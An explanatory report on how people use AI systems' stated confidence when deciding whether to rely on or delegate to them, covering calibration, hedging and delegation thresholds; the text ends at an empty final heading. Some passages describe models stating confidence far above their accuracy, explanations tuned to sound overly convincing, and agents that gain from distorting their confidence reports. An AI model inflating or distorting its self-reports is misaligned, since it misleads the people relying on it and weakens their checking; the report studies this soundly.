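# How People Weigh an AI System's Expressed Confidence When Deciding Whether to Rely on It

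## What a statement of confidence is and what it is worth to the person deciding

Chatbots, coding agents and diagnostic programs often give some sign of how sure they are of an answer. The sign may be a number ("85% confident"), a hedge, which is a phrase that marks an answer as uncertain ("I'm not sure, but"), or the manner of the reply, since a long and fluent explanation can sound surer than a short one. The user must then decide whether to use the answer, check it or do the work without the AI. Psychologists, computer scientists and economists have run experiments on this decision, at first with human advisors and more recently with AI systems, including large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of that work bears on whether people treat an AI's self-assessment as evidence about its competence, which can count for or against an answer, or as reassurance,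 which makes them more comfortable with an answer they were going to accept anyway.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a software engineer working through a list of feature requests with an AI coding agent. For each request, the agent reports how confident it is, and she either hands the job over or writes the code herself. Handing it over takes little effort but may fail, while writing the code herself takes more effort but works. Economists would call her the principal, the person who decides whether to rely on the AI and bears the result. Giving the AI a whole task is called delegation, and here she must decide whether to delegate before seeing any code. If she keeps the job, she never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded.

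### Confidence and its quality

Stated confidence is what an AI system tells the user, in words or numbers, about how likely it is to be right. Model confidence is the probability of being right that researchers can compute from the model itself, whether or not the user sees it. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

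Users normally see none of this, so they use the wording alone to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate is the answer's perceived accuracy. In an example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model's confidence in its answer is 0.46, but a person who has read its explanation gives the same answer a 0.95 chance of being right. Perceived accuracy also differs from self-confidence, which is how sure users are of their own judgement.

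The confidence a model states can differ greatly from the confidence computed from its probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same answers to a hard ten-option test, using models that got only 16 to 29% of the questions right. On average, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher. A user who relies on a model's stated confidence may therefore be relying on a figure that the model's own probabilities don't support.

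Researchers judge expressed confidence by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When calibration is perfect, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

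A system can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the simplest case, a model that is right 75% of the time and says "75%" after every answer, which gives it perfect calibration and no discrimination. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found the opposite case in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and 87 of them survived an audit. The model's average stated chance of success was 0.617, and it settled nine of the 87, a rate of 0.103. Yet the AUC was 0.714, and four of the nine successes came from the 17 problems that the model had rated at 75% or higher. That AUC is a rough figure because there were so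 few successes, some of them on closely linked problems, but the model's ranking of the problems was clearly more useful than the probabilities it stated.

Milder overconfidence is common on ordinary questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), when an OpenAI model reported confidence of 90 or more, its stated confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. An Anthropic model's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and scored each model by the squared distance between its stated probability and the outcome. Five of the 15 did worse than a guesser who picks at random and says "25%" each time. The questions were deliberately awkward, and some asked for facts that no model could have known, but the models differed enough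 that a user can't assume that what he or she has learned about one system applies to another.

### How experiments measure reliance

Reliance means acting on an AI's answer or delegating a task to it. Trust is an attitude, and people often have one without the other. For example, an engineer with a deadline may use code that she doubts. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace these terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues also count delegation that the user should have avoided as overreliance.

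Most experiments use some version of the judge-advisor design, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Sniezek and Buckley. One person, the judge, receives advice on a question from an advisor, who is usually out of sight, and then gives a final answer. In the fuller version, the judge also answers before the advice arrives, so researchers can see what the advice changed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people, often crowd workers, who had no particular knowledge of the task.

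The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It can be measured without first asking people for their own answers, which is useful when the questions are too hard for them to attempt alone. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used it for that reason in *I'm Not Sure, But*, an experiment on medical questions. But people also agree with an AI by coincidence. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants on their own were right 65% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a person and an AI with those accuracy rates and unrelated errors would agree 57.5% of the time even if the person never saw the AI's answers. Kim and colleagues therefore did not interpret the level of agreement itself and only compared groups that saw different versions of the answers.

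The switch rate avoids the problem by counting how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. It is a stricter measure, but it cannot measure reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this limit into their definition of the reliance level, which is the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own.

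Neither rate shows whether the person should have agreed or switched. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a switch rate of 100%, however accurate the AI is. Newer studies therefore split the disagreements by who was right. They count how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong, and how often people kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found this split in about ten of the 22 studies they examined.

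When the answer is a quantity, such as a distance or a price, researchers can measure how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first puts the distance between two cities at 400 km, hears 500 and settles on 450. The judge has moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the judge adopted it outright. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates would mean moving 50% of the way, so people on the whole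 give their own first guess too much weight. The gap between poor and neutral advisors was also strikingly small, at 5 percentage points.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unstable when the two are close. Researchers drop such cases or cut the values off at 0 and 1, and such choices can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), fitting one weight to all rounds together gave 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for a human expert, but averaging person by person gave 0.38 and 0.44, which put the human expert ahead. An average can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way to the advice, or from three in ten people adopting it and the rest ignoring it.

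The weight people give to advice doesn't capture reassurance, which is a more serious gap. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that even advice given zero weight made judges more confident in their final estimate when it was close to their first one. Someone reassured by an AI may keep the same answer but look less carefully for mistakes. To detect this, researchers need a record of checking. Kim and colleagues logged clicks on the sources under each answer and the time people spent. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted users' replies in real chatbot conversations into accepting, checking (asking for evidence or confirmation) and challenging (disputing the answer or proposing another). Chat logs show only the checking that users do by asking the chatbot, not what they look up elsewhere.

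### When a report is worth having

What should the engineer do with the agent's report? Let success be worth r to her. Doing the task herself costs e and always succeeds, which leaves her r − e. Delegating costs c and succeeds with probability p, which leaves her rp − c on average. Delegating is the better choice when

p > 1 − (e − c)/r

Arghal and colleagues use this threshold in a game about agents that benefit from distorting their reports, but it applies to any advisor. The term (e − c)/r is what she saves by delegating, as a share of what the job is worth. The larger the saving, the lower the chance of success she should accept.

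Suppose r = 10, e = 5.5 and c = 1. The threshold is then 1 − 4.5/10 = 0.55, and doing the task herself yields 4.5. If the AI is right 75% of the time and gives no confidence report, she should delegate every task, which yields an average of 7.5 − 1 = 6.5.

She now has one of two AIs, both right 75% of the time. AI A sounds sure on 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, it gets 750 right and sounds sure on 675 of those, and it gets 250 wrong and sounds sure on 200 of those. Its chance of being right is therefore 675/875, or 0.77, when it sounds sure and 75/125, or 0.60, when it sounds unsure. Both figures are above 0.55, so she should delegate either way, and the report is worth nothing to her. AI B also sounds sure on 90% of its right answers, but on only 30% of its wrong ones. Its chance of being right is 0.90 when it sounds sure and 0.30 when it sounds unsure,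 so she should delegate only when it sounds sure. She delegates three quarters of the tasks, at an average payoff of 8, and does the rest herself at 4.5, which raises her overall average from 6.5 to 7.125.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 75% | 75% |
| Sounds sure when right | 90% | 90% |
| Sounds sure when wrong | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of success when it sounds sure | 0.77 | 0.90 |
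| Chance of success when it sounds unsure | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Average payoff with the best use of the report | 6.5 | 7.125 |

If the engineer makes the best use of a confidence report, she can't end up worse off than with no report, because she is free to ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information by this best use and adds that real people may fall short of it. For example, if she takes back every task on which AI A sounds unsure, her average drops to about 6.44, slightly below what she would get by ignoring A's confidence.

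Even if A's reports of "77%" and "60%" were both exactly right, they wouldn't help her, because she would delegate every task anyway. A report is useful only if it can move her across the threshold for delegating, and whether it can depends on her situation as well as on the AI. If the task cost her only 4 to do herself, the threshold would be 0.70, A's two reports would fall on either side of it, and they would be worth 0.125 a task. The same principle applies to medical tests. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a paper on a rapid tuberculosis test, notes that a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the point at which treatment starts. A doctor who would treat even after a negative result therefore has no need to test.

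Bad calibration harms people who take the stated confidence at face value. An engineer with the payoffs above who believed ChatGPT's average stated confidence of 0.617 on those open conjectures would delegate them all, because 0.617 is above her threshold of 0.55. At the true success rate of 0.103, she would earn an average of 0.03 per task, against 4.5 for doing the work herself, on the generous assumption that she could settle open conjectures. The success rate did not come near 0.55 in any band of stated confidence. The ranking would still help someone with a much lower threshold, such as a mathematician with spare computing time who only wants to know which conjectures to try first.

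People in the laboratory do benefit from better discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed 110 participants clouds of moving dots in four colours and asked which colour was the most frequent. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence rating, could revise their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Four of the five groups had AIs that were right 66% of the time and differed only in AUC. Participants' final accuracy was 0.67 with an AUC of 0.5 and 0.78 with an AUC of 0.99. The fifth group also reached 0.78, with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99. Immediate feedback on every trial and a simple numerical rating made this about as favourable a setting as one could arrange. According to the accompanying theory, however, discrimination makes no difference to a user who is no better than chance,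 because he or she should accept the AI's answer whatever its confidence. AI A's user is in a similar position, because her own alternative is too expensive for any report to change her choice.

The threshold also casts doubt on how researchers count overreliance. Someone who rightly delegates everything to AI A will accept 250 wrong results in 1,000, and a conventional count would record each one as overreliance. Guo and colleagues object to this method, pointing to experiments in which people with an AI did worse than the AI alone. That result suggests people relied on the AI too little, even though most of the recorded losses came from accepting wrong advice. Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes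 from following it on the wrong occasions. This report uses overreliance to mean following the AI when it is wrong, because nearly all the experiments do, so a case of overreliance here may or may not have been a mistake of judgement.

### Telling evidence from reassurance

Suppose researchers add confidence reports to an AI's answers. If people use the reports as evidence, their reliance on wrong answers should fall more than their reliance on right ones. For example, a person who follows AI B's reports goes from accepting every answer to accepting 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If reliance falls equally on both, people have only become warier of the AI in general. If it rises on both, the reports have reassured them. The result depends on the AI as much as on its users. With AI A, even someone who followed the reports closely could do no better than accept 90% of the right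 answers and 80% of the wrong ones. In some experiments, the signal has no connection with the truth. Kim and colleagues attached hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. In such a design, hedges can affect reliance on right and wrong answers differently only if they prompt people to think again or look elsewhere.

Expressed confidence must also be able to count as evidence against the AI's answer. Before AI B reports, the odds that it is right are 3 to 1. A sure report multiplies the odds by three, to 9 to 1, because B sounds sure three times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. An unsure report divides them by seven, to 3 to 7, so it is considerably more informative, though rarer. Even AI A's unsure report, which halves the odds, is more informative than its sure one, which raises them by an eighth. When an AI sounds sure most of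 the time, someone who uses its confidence as evidence should therefore react to unsure reports at least as strongly as to sure ones. B is right on 75% of all tasks, so if a person's belief that B is right rises to 0.90 on three quarters of them, it has to fall to 0.30 on the rest to average 0.75. A person who becomes more confident in the AI after "I'm certain" but ignores "I'm not sure" will, on average, believe that the AI is better than it is.

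People should also give an AI's confidence less weight once experience has shown it to be uninformative. Psychologists use the term confidence heuristic for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. If people keep this habit despite contrary experience, the confidence seems to be reassuring them rather than informing them. Researchers have to distinguish uninformative confidence from confidence that is merely inflated. The sensible response to ChatGPT's forecasts about its conjectures is to scale the numbers down but keep their order, because the ranking is still useful. Learning from experience is also harder outside the laboratory. The engineer sees an outcome only when she delegates, so if she keeps every job on which the agent sounds unsure, she will never discover whether it would have failed at them.

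The hardest behaviour to interpret is checking. Suppose that the engineer can review the agent's code at a cost k, that a review always exposes a failure, and that she then does the job herself. The review saves her r − e whenever the agent has failed, so it is worth doing when (1 − p)(r − e) is greater than k. In the running example r − e is 4.5, so the review is worth 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 when AI B sounds sure and about 1.03 when AI A does. If k is 0.8, she is right to skip the review when B sounds sure and wrong to skip it when A sounds equally sure, but an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

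Less checking therefore doesn't prove reassurance, because it is the rational response to high confidence from a source the user knows to be calibrated. To show reassurance, an experiment has to find that a confident tone stops people checking even though it carries no information, or that it still stops them after they have had the chance to learn that it carries none. Trusting miscalibrated confidence can make people greatly undervalue checking. If a model's stated confidence is 98% but it is right 82% of the time, the engineer's review appears to be worth 0.09 but is actually worth 0.81, nine times as much.

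Even when a confidence figure is calibrated, only some users can rely on it alone. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes people who have relevant knowledge the model lacks from people who don't. Those who don't can use a calibrated probability directly in their decision. But an engineer who remembers that this part of the codebase broke the last two releases knows something that the agent's 90% may not reflect, so it may still be worth her time to look at the code.

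## How people judge confidence from wording and length

When a chatbot gives no confidence figure, users can judge its confidence only from its prose. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well that prose conveys the model's own confidence by comparing it with how accurate readers thought the same answers were.

### What readers can tell from an ordinary explanation

The study had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Some read multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others read short-answer trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with the AI's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants then chose their own final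 answer.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read default explanations, which are what a model writes when simply asked to explain its answer. These readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The difference, called the discrimination gap, ranged from 0.14 to 0.19, which shows that readers received little of the information the models' probabilities held about which answers were likely to be wrong.

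The calibration gap is the matching difference in calibration error between readers and models. Researchers calculate the error by sorting answers into bands by confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Suppose someone gives half the answers a 90% chance of being right and the other half 60%, and 70% of the first half and 55% of the second are right. The differences are 0.20 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.125. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' errors were 0.26 and 0.29, against 0.10 and 0.15 for the models, mainly because readers thought the AI was more accurate than it was. On the trivia questions the gap was small, with errors of 0.17 for readers and 0.14 for the model, but GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident while its readers were still too confident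 in some answers.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the calibration gap. The researchers wanted questions from the whole range of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who expected it to do as well as usual would have overestimated it. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on how people rank the answers. There was also no good evidence that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among readers of GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the rest.

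Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound surer than the model's probabilities warrant. First, developers tune models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer detailed ones, so the models may learn to write explanations that are too convincing. Second, a model that has already given an answer tends to continue with text that supports it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a result that fits the second reason. Models gave higher and less well calibrated confidence to answers when the prompt presented them as the model's own rather than the user's.

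### What happens when the wording and length change

The second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied the wording and length of the AI's explanations. The wording was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and the format was a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement with no reasons. The median length, depending on the model, was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, 24 to 34 for short ones and nine for bare statements.

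Wording strongly affected perceived accuracy, which rose with all three models from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" and again to "sure". People also gave short explanations more credence than bare statements of nine words, and gave long explanations of a hundred words more credence than short ones. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

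Both AUCs are also lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 in the first experiment, as expected from the design. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, so wrong answers were about as likely as right ones to include "I am sure", and anyone who relied on the wording added noise to their estimates. Their reliance was understandable, since nobody had told them that the wording was uninformative. The experiment shows that people use wording and length as signs of accuracy, but it can't show whether they would stop if they had reason to.

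Changing the wording also changed the content, because the researchers asked the models to explain why they were unsure and the models gave reasons. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity, but its long "not sure" explanation suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Its short one ended by naming a different option as correct. Readers who lowered their estimates may have been responding to the argument as well as the tone. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the overall pattern was the same.

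Other studies suggest that the effect of length depends on how much longer the answer is and what the extra words contain. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people were better at accepting correct AI answers and rejecting incorrect ones when the answers were medium-length rather than short. Long answers brought no comparable benefit. Some explanation therefore seems to help people judge an answer, up to a point. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the length of a chatbot's answers and how much they persuaded people. But that study tested tailoring answers to the user, which added only 21 words, while the long explanations tested by Steyvers and colleagues were 40 to 81 words longer than the short ones. It also can't separate the effect of length from that of tailoring.

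*Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of responses to the same query, one of them objectively better, and asked which they found more trustworthy. Many chose the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Naming sources raised trust the most, but only on factual and technical questions. Clarity and detail are weak evidence that an answer is true, though they are reasonable things to want from it.

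### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to "I am not sure", an AI could use the phrase only when its model confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule that chose the wording based on model confidence. For GPT-3.5, the reader got "not sure" when model confidence was 0.65 or below, "somewhat sure" when it was above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" when it was above 0.75.

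The researchers simulated an AI that followed the rule by keeping only the responses from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the rule. No participant used such an AI.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
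| Calibration error of model confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error of readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error of readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. For GPT-4o, it also brought readers' calibration error below the model's own. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on these same responses. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with default explanations. The simulation also doesn't account for learning. With practice, people might have followed the AI's wording more closely if it had been consistently informative.

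However, judging the AI better did not lead participants to better answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time and were slightly less accurate than the AI (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2). When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Selecting the responses with matched wording did not raise participants' accuracy.

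The reason is that knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't tell anyone what the right answer is. Suppose the AI's answer to a four-option question has probability p of being right. A person who knows nothing about the subject and picks one of the other three options at random will be right with probability (1 − p)/3, which is greater than p only if p is below 0.25. If the AI gives its answer a 40% chance and is well calibrated, each of the others has on average a 20% chance, so this person should keep the AI's answer even though it is probably wrong. The participants couldn't leave a question blank or pass it to an expert, so they had no way to act on their doubts. The software engineer from the previous section can write the code herself, so the same improvement in judgement could help her a good deal.

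### The same phrase in different settings

Matched wording works only if readers take a phrase to mean roughly what the designer intended. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *REL-A.I.* with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing. The points did not affect their pay. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants, who each played with several agents.

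In the first experiment, one agent mixed strong phrases with moderate ones such as "I'm pretty sure it's", and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with weak ones such as "it could be". Players relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the less confident agent (54% against 49% in the paper's text, 57% against 52% in a table). The effect was larger for some phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", which players relied on 20% more often. Yet they rated the less confident agent as less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 against 3.35, and only 40% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the other. Players seem to have judged each phrase against the agent's usual wording, so "pretty sure" sounded more confident when it came from the agent that was usually less sure.

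People make similar adjustments for one another, which is reasonable because a cautious speaker's "pretty sure" may mean more than a boaster's. But these adjustments complicate the designer's task, because even if two AIs both said "I'm pretty sure" only when they had a 70% chance of being right, people would still rely on the phrase more from one than from the other.

The second experiment varied the agent's name and greeting. Players relied on moderate phrases 47% of the time when the agent was called Agent37821, and 49% when it was called Gordon. A third agent, Marvin, began half of its replies with "I'm happy to help!", and players relied on moderate phrases in those replies 57% of the time. The greeting contains no information about geography, the subject of the questions, and it barely changed how competent people thought the agent was. Of the paper's results, this one looks most like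 an effect of reassurance. The third experiment varied the subject. Players relied on moderate phrases in 59 to 60% of mathematics questions but only 50% of law questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as calculating machines. If so, this difference reflects a belief about competence, though that belief may be outdated for language models.

The wording still affected reliance far more than the setting did. In the first experiment, players relied on strong phrases 95% of the time and on weak ones about 10% of the time. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because these players couldn't see the answer and had little else to go on. Zhou and colleagues left plain statements, which contain no such phrases, out of the game because their earlier work had found that people rarely override them. An AI that omits hedges may therefore sound confident even if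 it never says it is.

Each person is consistent in the probability they attach to a phrase like "probably", but people differ greatly from one another, according to research going back to the 1980s that Zhou and colleagues cite. This is why the game compared each player's choices across agents, not one group of players with another. If two engineers should both delegate above 55%, but one takes "probably" to mean 50% and the other takes it to mean 70%, the same word from the same agent will lead the first to keep the job and the second to hand it over.

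Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much their participants agreed. They averaged each person's ratings for each of the nine combinations of wording and length, then correlated these averages between every pair of people. The mean correlation was about 0.55 for the two sets of multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for the trivia. This agreement is only moderate, and the correlations may overstate it. A correlation measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together, so it would be perfect even if one person rated every combination 30 points higher than the other.

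Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, and the next section covers how people use them. A hedge that affects how accurate people think an answer is may not affect their decisions.

### How well stated confidence tracks correctness in 2026

A user who can't tell much from a chatbot's wording can ask how sure it is. How well its stated confidence matches its accuracy varies with the model and the difficulty of the question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it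 the hard-easy effect.

One of the sets let the researchers vary difficulty without changing the type of question. The models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers took the true chances from US life tables. For the one-year range, models stated an average chance of 34% when the true chance was about 10%. Across all four ranges, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stated 53.5% and scored 54.2%. The six chat models stated 66.5% and scored 52.8%.

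The difficulty of the task matters for newer models too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98% on an easy chart-reading quiz and was right 97% of the time. With the same average confidence, it was right 82% of the time on the harder task of searching through documents, as reported in the previous section. Users who see the same stated confidence on both tasks might not be able to tell that one is harder. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident on the quiz, stating 89% and getting 97% right. The forecasts about open conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues collected are an extreme case of overconfidence on hard problems.

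The best models are now about as good as a person at this. On the questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average squared error of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had 0.105, though one volunteer is too few for a firm comparison. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst score, 0.367.

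Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.77 depending on the model and the test (0.5 is chance). It better predicted whether the model would give the answer to the user, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average.

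This may be partly because a model that withholds answers below a certain confidence will make its confidence look like a good predictor of what it withholds. Kumaran therefore took four models that don't reason at length and removed the part of their stated confidence that could be predicted from their answer probabilities. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median AUC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had found that stated confidence draws on more than these probabilities, and took this as a sign that models evaluate the quality of their answers. Kumaran's result suggests that much of this additional information reflects the model's commitment to its answer. Users who hear "I'm 95% sure" may therefore learn more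 about how firmly the model will stick to its answer than about whether the answer is right.

An AUC in the 0.7s is useful but leaves many errors undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gave, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. A user who accepts only the answers such a model is most confident in also rejects many right ones.

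The usefulness of stated confidence also depends on when the user asks for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50 before solving, no better than chance, and 0.79 after. The gain was modest for questions that only required recalling a fact. Stated confidence can therefore be much more informative to someone reading a finished solution than to someone deciding whether to give the model the problem.

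## What numerical confidence scores do to reliance

A score such as "80%" is less ambiguous than "pretty sure", and researchers can test its effect by showing it to only some people. The score may change how likely people think the AI is to be right, change how often they rely on it, and improve their decisions. Each of these effects can occur without the next, which helps explain why accounts of whether confidence scores work often disagree.

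### An early experiment

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence scores on 72 crowd workers in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). The workers read short profiles from 1994 US census data, giving details such as age, occupation and education, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw some information from the AI and chose whether to keep their own prediction or use the AI's. After each case they learned whether they and the AI had been right. Each worker did 20 practice cases and then 40 that counted, earning five cents for a right final answer and losing two for a wrong one.

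There were eight conditions with nine workers in each. Half of all the workers saw a confidence score, worded as the model being correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to use it without seeing it. Half worked with an AI that wasn't given the person's marital status, the most important fact in the profile, although the workers were. The researchers checked that the model's probabilities matched the real outcomes well. They chose equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of model confidence between 50% and 100%. This gave the AI more hard cases than usual, and it got 75% of the cases right overall.

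Workers who saw confidence scores used the AI's prediction more often than those who didn't, mainly when the score was above 80%. Scores between 50% and 80% made little difference, although workers seemed to rely on the AI slightly less when they saw a score below 60%. Workers without scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level, so they apparently couldn't tell when it was likely to be wrong. The pattern was the same when workers couldn't see the AI's prediction. A high score was enough to make many of them hand over the decision, though they had already worked on the case and seen how the AI did on earlier ones.

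Reliance rose most where the AI was most accurate, as it should if people use scores as evidence. The AI was more accurate than the workers in every band, so even a low score gave them no good reason to prefer their own answer. Their weak response to low scores therefore need not be a sign of reassurance.

Final accuracy did not improve significantly. Zhang and colleagues had expected workers to beat the AI on low-confidence cases by using their own judgement, but the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the workers, who were right only 65% of the time overall. A low score gave workers reason to doubt the AI, but they had no better judgement of their own to use instead. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI already, so they had few mistakes to correct. The researchers consider this a likely explanation, but they did not test it by comparing tasks where people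 and the AI find different cases hard. Knowing the person's marital status when the AI didn't apparently gave workers too small an advantage to improve accuracy significantly.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a gain. Suppose a worker disagrees with the AI on four of the 16 cases with scores above 80%, and seeing the scores raises the switch rate on those four from 30% to 60%, adding 1.2 switches. If the AI is right in 85% of these disagreements, the worker gains about 1.0 right answers and loses about 0.2, a net gain of 0.8 answers in 40, or two percentage points. Over 40 cases, chance alone makes one worker's accuracy vary by six or seven points, so a comparison of 36 workers with 36 others would probably miss a two-point gain.

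### When people have something to fall back on

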